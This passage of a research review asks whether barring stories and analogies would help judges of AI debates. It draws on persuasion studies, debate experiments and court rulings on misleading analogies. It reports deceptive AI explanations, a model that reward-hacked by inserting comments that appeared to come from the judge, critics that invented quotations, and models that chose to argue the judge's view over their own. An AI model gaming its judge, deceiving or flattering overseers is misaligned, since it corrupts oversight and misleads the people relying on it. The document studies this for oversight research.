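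These studies differ on whether asking for more facts helps, but none shows an advantage for stories. According to Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2025) barred AI systems from using facts and evidence and concluded that facts were important to persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that such a rule might make a model worse at conversation generally. The same objection would apply to an experiment that told a model not to use stories or analogies. If the model then persuaded fewer people, the cause could be the absence of stories and analogies or the awkwardness of avoiding them.

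### Honest and deceptive explanations

Unlike any of the political experiments, *Deceptive explanations by large language models...* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system arguing for a true answer with one arguing for a false answer, using news headlines. People revised their beliefs about misinformation more often after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Deceptive explanations also did more harm than an AI system's wrong labels on headlines given without an explanation. Logically invalid explanations had less effect because people found them less credible.

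This result is the closest anyone has come to measuring a deceptive advantage for AI-written arguments, but it does not necessarily mean that deception is inherently more convincing. Suppose 70 out of 100 people start with the right answer, and any explanation persuades one in five of the people who disagree with it. An honest explanation then changes the minds of 6 of the 30 people who were wrong, while a deceptive one changes the minds of 14 of the 70 who were right. The deceptive explanation gains more because more people start out disagreeing with it, as in the earlier example of a judge who sides with any storyteller in one debate out of five.

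The gain is still real, as is the harm to anyone who consults a deceptive AI system. But the experiment is weak evidence for a ban on stories, because it compared whole explanations, and an explanation of why a headline is true may contain a story, a statistic, an invented source or all three.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations from an AI system that was sometimes wrong but never trying to deceive. They asked 320 people to predict, from descriptions, whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers call these explanations narratives because they are in continuous prose, but they are not stories about people pursuing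 aims.

The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI system more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme style had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

Following the AI system more often should have helped, because it was right about 70% of the time. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong. In some conditions, the increase was larger for wrong predictions.

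Even an equal increase would have improved accuracy only slightly. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by 3.5 points (0.7 × 5) from the right ones and fallen by 1.5 points (0.3 × 5) from the wrong ones, a net gain of 2 points. With 80 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small, so it is better evidence that explanations increase trust than that they leave accuracy unchanged.

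Persuasive wording may also have made people worse at spotting the system's mistakes. About 31% of those who saw no explanation or a neutral one made more accurate predictions than GPT-4o did, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive or extremely persuasive one. Supporters of a ban would expect this difference, but it was not statistically significant. If it is real, persuasive style caused it, and a debater could use that style without any story or analogy.

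Advice intended to mislead does not always succeed. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. One claim was that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles. It is set in New York, but the misleading adviser pointed out that its production company mainly works in Hollywood. Accuracy nevertheless rose slightly after misleading advice, and rose more after advice containing obvious absurdities.

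People in this study learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could work out which advisers to distrust, and some reported doing so. A debate judge who never learns the true answer would not have that chance. The advice also contained useful information, since the remark about Hollywood hints that where a story is set and where it was filmed are different things. The researchers wrote the advice by hand, and each style covered only five claims, so differences between styles may reflect differences between claims. More worryingly, confidence rose after every style of advice, including those that did not improve accuracy.

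### When the judge is an AI system

The judge in an AI debate may also be an AI system, since people could not read every debate in a large training run. Designers could train a judge to predict the verdicts people would give, or have a general-purpose model judge the debates directly.

A judge trained on human verdicts is likely to learn human weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would persuade people. When it chose replies for Llama models, they made more claims and a smaller share of the claims were accurate, even though nobody had instructed it to favor inaccurate claims. A judge that predicts which debater people will find convincing has much the same task as this model. One difference is that people judging a debate would have heard the opponent's reply before giving the verdicts the judge learns from.

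General-purpose models can also accept bad arguments. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues had one model try to convince another of a claim on a controversial topic. GPT-3.5 was convinced 41% more often when the persuader used fallacies than when it reasoned logically, and GPT-4 was convinced 69% more often.

Those models are long out of date, and the figures are relative increases. A rise of 69% could be from 10% of conversations to 17%, or from 50% to 85%, so the figures do not show that GPT-4 gave in more often than GPT-3.5. They also pool many kinds of fallacy, with no separate rate for false analogies. Because the topics were controversial, a model that changed its position had not necessarily moved from a true answer to a false one.

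*The Earth is Flat because...*, another paper from 2023, avoided that last problem by using factual questions. Its researchers took questions that models had answered correctly and argued for a wrong answer, using repetition and appeals to logic, authority and emotion. Models of that period often gave up the right answer. No opponent defended the right answer, so this tested consultancy, in which only one adviser argues.

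The appearance of evidence can mislead AI judges too. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) altered answers in several ways, including adding fake references, and asked people and AI models which answer was better. Both were vulnerable to the changes, to different degrees. A ban on stories and analogies would not cover fake references.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges resist sympathetic stories better than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The federal judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, even when prompted to behave more like a human judge.

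If other AI judges respond as GPT-4o did, a debater would gain more by citing authorities, real or not, than by making a person in the case likable. But this result comes from one case and one model. The sympathetic details were also legally irrelevant, which a judge trained on legal texts may recognize. A misleading story in a debate is more likely to concern what happened, which a judge cannot dismiss as irrelevant.

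To measure how good a judge is, we need to know how often it accepts sound arguments as well as fallacious ones. A judge that accepts 30% of fallacious arguments and 90% of sound ones is much better at telling them apart than a judge that accepts 10% of fallacious arguments and 20% of sound ones. A useful test would therefore pair each fallacious argument with a sound one on the same question. It would also need some fallacious arguments for true answers, because a judge that already knows the answer can reject a fallacious argument for a false one without noticing the fallacy.

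False analogies are a particularly demanding test for AI judges because rejecting one can require knowledge of the subject. A judge may be able to spot an attack on an opponent's character from the wording alone, but it has to know some physics to reject the comparison of the atom to the solar system. A strong AI judge knows that physics, so this analogy may be less likely to mislead it than most people. But a judge that rejects familiar analogies like this one might still be misled by one about a field it doesn't understand.

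### What a ban on stories would leave in place

In the experiments on political persuasion, the information prompt was at least as effective as storytelling. A deceptive debater barred from telling stories could instead present many specific claims, some of them false, so the ban might barely lower its chance of winning. The ban might also do little harm to honest debaters, who could use facts too. That is less certain if the ban also covers analogies, because the information prompt relied on them.

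Stories may matter more when debaters have to quote from a document the judge can see, because a deceptive debater then can't invent research findings and would have to mislead with true facts. The persuaders in the political experiments could assert anything, so their results apply less to these debates than to debates without that restriction.

Facts are also easier to check than stories. The AI fact-checker that Hackenburg and colleagues used could look up a claim about hospital waiting times, but nobody could look up an unnamed person whom a model said it had met online. An AI judge with web search could check some facts during a debate, and a debater who expected this would have less reason to invent statistics. Search would help least when the answer is not already on the web, which is when debate is most needed.

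Rebutting false claims also takes space. If a deceptive debater makes 28 claims in a speech and ten are inaccurate, an honest opponent with the same word limit has room to explain what is wrong with only two or three, and the judge may accept the rest. Limiting the number of claims each side can make, or having judges disregard claims without a source, would address this more directly than a ban on stories.

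## Whether the honest side wins AI debates when rhetoric is free

Most experiments on AI persuasion have no opposing debater. Experiments on AI debate do, and they mostly use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often judges reach the truth. The debaters were generally free to tell stories and draw analogies. If judges do well anyway, a ban looks less necessary, although they might have done even better without the stories and analogies.

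### Early experiments with hidden texts

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In a second version, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers also ran both versions with GPT-4 arguing in place of the humans.

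Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Both studies limited the length of speeches but not their style.

| Debaters | Judge | Accuracy with no debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
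|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy except when GPT-4 argued. GPT-4 quoted less than the human debaters did and often repeated its quotations.

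Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were by using stronger and weaker models, and by having some models write up to 16 versions of a speech and keep the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Models that won more debates overall had a larger advantage when arguing for the true answer. Persuasive skill as a whole therefore helped the honest side more, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts for stories and analogies.

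But part of that skill was finding the right quotation, and a deceptive debater can't produce a verified quotation that isn't in the story. The result may therefore be due more to evidence than to rhetoric.

Michael and colleagues came closer to separating the two by classifying the debates that judges got wrong. Their percentages imply about 24 such debates. They attributed only two to rhetoric and style. In seven, the deceptive debater appealed to a mistaken intuition, which a misleading analogy could also do. The most common problem, in 11 debates, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

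Later results were less uniform. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters to win, like selecting their best speeches, made judges more accurate on questions about stories the judges could not read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with having the judge answer without one. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

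### Claims about COVID-19

The judges of the science fiction questions had no opinions about the answers beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o, instructed to use persuasive rhetoric and put winning first, argued over whether each claim was true, citing sources the researchers had given them.

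The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 5 for skeptical ones.

The consultancies also show how persuasive true and false answers were when nobody argued back.

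| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Honest consultants changed the minds of 75% of the judges who disagreed with them, compared with 51% for deceptive consultants. But because more judges started out right, deceptive consultants turned about 71 right answers into wrong ones, while honest consultants corrected only about 62 wrong ones. The truth may not always be more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, AI systems argued as persuasively for false claims as for true ones.

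Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Among judges who began strongly confident in the right answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers held with strong confidence. It corrected 33% of them and consultancy corrected 42%, a difference that could be due to chance.

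GPT-4o misled far fewer people when it faced an opponent. This is evidence against premise 3, which holds that an opponent's rebuttal does not remove the deceptive side's advantage. The evidence is only indirect for stories, because nobody recorded how often the debaters told them, and speeches built on cited sources may have contained few.

### Science questions with no text to quote

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, gave debaters more room to mislead. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no special text to quote from. They debated ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words and was again told to use "persuasive rhetoric" and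 treat winning as the main objective.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

The 16-point rise is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. It finished only 9 points above the consultancy group. With just 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

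A second group judged debates and then discussed them with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, but this rise was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Together, the two groups' results make it likely that debate helped people even when both sides were encouraged to use rhetoric.

The AI judges did not improve so consistently. The table shows results for six that the researchers tested without assigning them any beliefs.

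| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned the answers in training, so debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon correct answers. Gemma, a very small model, ended up performing no better than chance.

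Rhetoric may not have caused Gemma's result, even though the result is what supporters of a ban would expect if rhetoric overwhelms weak judges. A judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would also drop to about 50% after two plain speeches of similar length if it relied on them instead of its own knowledge. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told judges to rely on their earlier answer and the debate, not on general knowledge.

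### Judges who check and judges who summarize

Some weak judges do benefit from debate, and they differ from those that don't partly in how they respond to an objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic either agreed or objected. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right.

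The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. Debate raised scores by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairs, judges who reached the right verdict after a full debate had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time. In the other two pairs, judges checked less when a critic was present. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for one judge and from 67% to 53% for the other. These judges tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it.

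Checking can't be the whole explanation, because the critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were no better than the judges at recognizing right solutions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that adds math problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Still, a judge who runs a counterexample through a program has less need to rely on how convincing the critic sounds.

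Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first objection. Removing the later rebuttals changed no more than 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs. But neither model in this experiment had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so a longer exchange had few deliberate deceptions to expose.

### What debaters learn when training rewards winning

Prompting a model for persuasive rhetoric draws on what it has already learned about persuasion, while training lets it learn what works on a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve math problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. This kind of training often leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

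When the model worked without an opponent, it learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's approval rose while the solutions became less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy during training peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one.

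The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues say it also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but in training they learned the same nitpicking as critics told to argue as strongly as possible.

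The experiments with a weakened judge come closest to showing what happens when both sides use manipulative rhetoric. The critic often invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations too, yet both the judge's verdicts and the solutions became more accurate.

This resembles the invented example in which an honest story works as a rebuttal. But the solver's reply could also point out that a quotation was fake or explain the math again, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those replies from the effect of the capital letters.

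None of the tricks that Kenton and colleagues describe was a story or an analogy, which is unsurprising for math problems. They expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in subjects where answers can't be checked so precisely. Their results also give no reason to assume that the truth will persuade by itself. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions well.

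### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A model that argues for a false answer may or may not believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a model's beliefs affect how well it argues. They gave four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise or the law. They asked each question five times and then in different words, kept the 145 that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's consistent answer as its belief.

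The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides of every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments by the same model, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant. Arguments against the belief also tended to cite more evidence, give more examples and attack the opponent more.

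The results offer evidence both for and against premise 2. The win rates suggest that a debater defending something it thinks is false is at a disadvantage, as Irving and colleagues hoped. The quality ratings suggest that such a debater compensates with polish and examples. This is close to the worry that debaters without evidence will turn to stories and analogies, and a judge who rewarded those qualities could favor the insincere side. In these debates the extra polish was apparently not enough, since models still did worse when they argued against their beliefs.

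The judge's own beliefs could also explain the win rates. It chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, regardless of which models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, as similarly trained models often might, each debater would seem more persuasive when it argued for what the judge already believed. That would also explain how arguments with lower ratings could win.

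The experiment could not measure judge accuracy because the questions had no verifiable answers. A debater who sincerely believed a false answer would also have the advantage of arguing for its belief, and this may happen often on very hard questions.

Models also don't always choose to argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with a model, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. If designers let debaters choose their answers, some may pick the one the judge is more likely to accept.

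### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have varied the use of analogies or storytelling in an AI debate. In the studies above, both sides could use both devices, so the results can't show how accurate judges would be without them. Liu and colleagues varied other devices, and did not give the opposing side a chance to respond.

A direct test would use the same questions and debaters under four conditions: neither debater may tell stories, only the honest one may, only the deceptive one may, or both may. Comparing the first and last conditions would show the effect of a ban, and comparing the first three would show how much more stories help the deceptive debater than the honest one. Testing analogies the same way would require only three more conditions, because the condition that allows neither stories nor analogies would be the baseline for both tests.

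The questions need established answers that the judge doesn't know. The claims about COVID-19 would work better than questions about science fiction stories, because a debater can hardly explain what happens in a story without telling part of it. Some questions should involve people's motives and others only physical causes, since stories may matter more for questions about motives.

Several details could spoil the result:

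- **Replies.** Debaters must write new replies in each condition, because they will have different speeches to answer.
- **Order.** Both debaters should write each round at the same time, because Carro and colleagues found that judges favored whoever spoke second.
- **Clues.** Each judge should see one debate, or an even mixture, so that storytelling doesn't give away which side is deceptive.
- **Use.** Someone has to count the stories. If debaters rarely tell any when they may, the conditions will hardly differ.

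Debaters also need a chance to adapt to each rule, but training separate debaters for every condition would be expensive. Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). It had a model write 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, then calculated which ones a debater trying to win would choose. On ten programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. The same method could find the most persuasive speeches that contain no stories. It can also vary how hard each side tries to win, which would show whether stories become more dangerous as deceptive debaters improve.

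The experiment would have to be large. If a ban raised accuracy from 66% to 70%, as in one of the invented examples, researchers would need about 2,100 independent judgments in each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 92 people in each condition, as in the debate group from October 2026, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points or more.

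That is still feasible. At 11 minutes per judgment, the average in the COVID-19 study, the two conditions would take about 800 hours, and Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than a thousand. Measuring a deceptive advantage of 4 points would take about 6,200 judgments in each of three conditions, because it depends on the difference between two differences. A team with a limited budget should therefore start by comparing debates in which neither side may tell stories with debates in which both may.

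## What a ban would have to define, and what it would cost

Before designers can test or impose a ban, they need a rule for what debaters may not say. Premise 4 of the case for a ban is that designers can define and enforce such a rule, and that it would hinder honest debaters less than deceptive ones.

### Statements on the border

The table shows whether a ban would cover five kinds of statement common in ordinary argument. Here, an account of events counts as a story only if it involves agents with aims.

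| Kind of statement | Example | Would a ban cover it? | Why an honest debater might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal precedent | A court upheld a similar contract in 1990, so this one is valid | Yes, as an analogy | Courts often have to follow earlier rulings |
| Scientific model | The drug damaged rats' livers, so it may damage people's | Yes, as an analogy | There may be no human trials yet |
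| Counterexample of the same form | Whales live in the sea and so do sharks, but sharks are not whales | Yes, as an analogy | It shows that a pattern of reasoning is invalid |
| Timeline | The company took out a loan in March, its auditor resigned in April, and it went bankrupt in May | Unclear | The question may be about what happened when |
| Causal explanation | A pipe froze, burst and flooded the basement | No, unless someone turned the heating off on purpose | The question may be about why something happened |

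A ban that covered precedents and animal experiments would make many legal and medical questions impossible to debate honestly. A ban on only false analogies would require a referee to tell them from sound ones, which have the same form. In a debate about a drug's safety, for example, the two sides may disagree about whether human livers are enough like rat livers for rat experiments to be informative. The referee would have to settle that disagreement to enforce the ban, and a referee who could do that would have little need for the debate.

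The counterexample about sharks could answer this argument: everyone with a certain disease has a certain antibody, this patient has the antibody, so this patient has the disease. The counterexample provides no information about patients, but it shows that reasoning of this form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. An honest debater could rebut this argument without the counterexample by pointing out that healthy people may have the antibody too. But when a flaw is harder to put into words, a familiar case with an obviously false conclusion may be the only demonstration the judge can follow.

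Whether a timeline counts as a story depends on the definition, and *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* collects several. Kenneth Burke's requires an actor, an action, a goal, a scene and an instrument, plus some trouble that upsets the balance among them. Nobody in the bankruptcy timeline has a goal, so a ban based on Burke's definition would allow it, and debaters could list events and leave the judge to imagine the motive, as jurors do. Jerome Bruner emphasized that events take their meaning from their place in a sequence. The timeline might count as a story by that standard, so a ban based on it might stop an honest debater from giving the dates.

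On some questions, each side's answer is a story. The same article describes the 2008 Wisconsin trial of Mark Jensen, whose wife, Julie, had died after swallowing a poison found in antifreeze. Ten days before her death, she gave a neighbor a letter that named her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution argued that he had killed her, and the defense argued that she had killed herself and framed him. The letter fits both accounts, and neither side could have stated its answer without describing what someone did and why. The article concludes that banning stories at trial would be unworkable.

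Even if the ban were clearly defined, a referee, perhaps a third AI model, would have to apply it. Suppose one statement in 20 breaks the rule, and the referee recognizes 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of permitted statements. Out of 1,000 statements, the referee would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of the penalties would be mistakes. Training could make enforcement harder, because debaters would learn to tell stories that the referee does not recognize as violations.

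### Courts and the unfinished picture

Courts have long used partial bans. Lawyers may tell stories and draw analogies in closing arguments, but judges can bar ones that might mislead a jury. Several American cases concern analogies that compare finding proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, to recognizing an unfinished picture.

In *People v. Katzenberger* (2009), Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote for a California appeals court in the case of a man accused of injuring the mother of his child. The prosecutor had shown the jury six pieces of an eight-piece puzzle of the Statue of Liberty, leaving out the torch and part of the face. She told jurors they knew beyond a reasonable doubt what the picture was, then added the missing pieces to confirm it. When the defense objected, she replied that she was using the picture just as she might use a story.

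The court found that the comparison encouraged jurors to jump to a conclusion, because most people would recognize the statue well before the sixth piece. It also found that the comparison put a number on reasonable doubt, since six pieces out of eight is 75%.

The California Supreme Court case *People v. Centeno* (2014) involved a man accused of sexually abusing a seven-year-old girl. The prosecutor showed jurors an outline of California and asked them to imagine a trial to decide which state it was. Some of the imaginary testimony was incomplete or wrong, such as a claim that San Diego is in the north, but the prosecutor said there could be no reasonable doubt that the state was California.

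Both prosecutors relied on a real similarity, since puzzles and trials can both involve missing or mistaken information. But people can recognize the statue from a few pieces because they already know what it looks like. Jurors have no finished picture of the alleged crime to compare with the evidence. They also have to decide whether the witnesses are telling the truth, whereas nobody doubts that the puzzle pieces belong to the same picture.

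The Supreme Court of California raised a similar objection, that the outline was "immediately recognizable and irrefutable" and had nothing to do with the evidence. The real case depended on the credibility of a child who had given conflicting accounts. The prosecutor had also implied that she only needed to offer a reasonable account of events, which was a separate mistake because a reasonable account can still leave reasonable doubt.

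These two rulings also describe four similar cases, which the table includes.

| Court | Comparison | What happened at the trial | Decision on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1988 | A puzzle of Abraham Lincoln | The trial judge made the comparison | New trial |
| Federal, 1990 | A 500-piece puzzle with eight pieces missing | The defense objected and the judge corrected it | Improper but harmless |
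| Nevada, 1991 | A puzzle with 90% to 95% of its pieces | The jury also received the correct definition | Improper but harmless |
| California, 2009 | Six of eight pieces of the Statue of Liberty | The defense argued against it and the judge reread the definition | Improper but harmless |
| California, 2012 | A map of California with cities in the wrong places | The judge told jurors to disregard it | Improper but harmless |
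| California, 2014 | An outline of California and some mistaken testimony | Nobody objected | Conviction reversed |

Appeals courts apparently think a prompt correction can undo a misleading analogy. Their view is weak evidence of how jurors respond, because the courts presume that jurors follow instructions. The evidence of guilt was also strong in the 2009 and 2012 cases, while the 2014 case was close.

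In the 1990 case, the prosecutor introduced the puzzle in his opening statement. A defense lawyer then argued that many pieces were missing and others were not genuine. The prosecutor answered with the 500-piece puzzle, and the appeals court accepted this as a fair reply. In the 2014 case, the prosecutor introduced the outline in the last speech, so the defense had no chance to reply. Designers of AI debates could prevent this by banning new analogies from the final round.

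The Supreme Court of California declined to ban all analogies about reasonable doubt and instead judges each one separately. It also approved of charts, diagrams and comparisons based on the evidence in the case.

### When a plain statement will do

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when one side can make the other replace part of its evidence with a plain statement. Old Chief was on trial for assault and for having a gun despite an earlier conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit to having such a conviction so jurors would not learn that it was also for assault. The prosecution refused and used the official record, which named the crime.

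The Court agreed that prosecutors can normally choose their own evidence and use it to tell a full story. It observed, "A syllogism is not a story", and reasoned that a bare admission may carry less weight than the testimony it replaces. Jurors who notice a gap may also wonder what someone is hiding from them. *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) drew an agenda for empirical research from these claims about how jurors think.

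But the Court ruled in Old Chief's favor on the record of his earlier conviction, which was not part of the story of the crimes he was on trial for. Naming the conviction added nothing useful to his admission and might have led jurors to convict him because of his past.

The Court reached this decision by comparing the evidence with the available alternative. If another piece of evidence proves a point about as well and is less likely to prejudice the jury, the judge should give the original less weight when deciding whether to exclude it.

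A similar rule could work in AI debate. In the holiday debate, Alice could concede that expedited passports sometimes arrive in time. A referee could then remove Bob's story about the couple with the last-minute passports, because it would no longer prove anything in dispute. If Alice refused to concede, Bob could keep his story.

### Telling people to disregard something

Deleting the story after the judge has read it may not undo its influence. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of how inadmissible evidence affects jurors. Telling jurors to disregard the evidence did not eliminate its effect on their verdicts, although explaining why they should disregard it may have helped.

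Whether people disregard evidence also depends on the reason they are given. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, a judge told mock jurors to disregard a recording that incriminated the defendant. They did so when the judge explained that the recording was hard to hear, but not when the explanation was that the police had obtained it illegally. The jurors seem to have ignored the evidence only when they thought it was unreliable. This is encouraging for debate, because a referee would exclude an analogy for being misleading rather than for breaking a procedural rule.

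Stories may be harder to disregard than single facts. *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* argues that instructions to disregard evidence wrongly assume jurors can consider each item in isolation. Once an item becomes part of a story, it affects how jurors interpret the other evidence. The article recommends explaining to jurors why evidence is excluded and warning them before they hear anything prejudicial.

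AI debate has an advantage over a live trial because a referee can remove a passage before the judge reads it, so the judge doesn't have to try to forget it. But this makes the referee's mistakes more serious, because the judge can't see what was removed.

### What honest debaters would lose

A 2021 meta-analysis by Raymond Mar and colleagues, covering more than 75 samples and over 33,000 participants, found that people generally understand and remember stories better than expository text. A ban on narratives could therefore deprive an honest debater of a useful way to explain a complicated answer. But a story may also make a false claim easier to understand and remember.

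AI explanations can benefit from a similar change of format. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn technical explanations of AI predictions into prose, which they called stories. Some originals listed numbers showing how much each feature, such as a person's age, had affected the prediction. Others described a change that would have produced a different prediction. Users found the prose versions more convincing in 93% of cases for the first kind and 90% for the second.

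Prose versions of the number lists also tended to greatly improve users' understanding of how the AI model had reached its prediction, but they did not affect whether users agreed with it. A debate designer might want this combination from a good explanation.

However, the study provides little evidence of what would be lost by banning stories. The prose did not need to contain characters with aims, so a ban might not have covered it. Martens and colleagues also compared the prose with technical output that most people find hard to read, so a plain paragraph without a plot might have helped just as much.

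Experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s show the benefits of analogy more clearly. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. About one person in ten found it unaided. When people first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, and were told the story might help, about three in four found it.

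This example is both a story and an analogy, so a ban on either would have denied the participants its help. But the participants had to find a solution, whereas a debate judge chooses between answers the debaters have already stated. An honest debater could just say that several weak rays will work. The analogy would be more useful if the judge did not understand why they work.

The harm a ban would do depends on how hard the true answer is to explain. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, a plain correction about a fallen power line worked as well as one told as a story, but a judge might need more help to understand a counterintuitive result in physics. If true answers are usually harder to explain than false ones, a ban would hurt honest debaters more, but nobody seems to have measured whether true answers are harder to explain.

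### Misleading with true facts

A deceptive debater who can't use stories or analogies can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, how to order them and how to word them. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those who read how many patients survived each treatment, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read the equivalent figures for deaths.

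Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically how a debater can use this freedom. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, and can choose true evidence that supports both conclusions. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also comes to blame neglected maintenance, a conclusion the other side had no reason to challenge.

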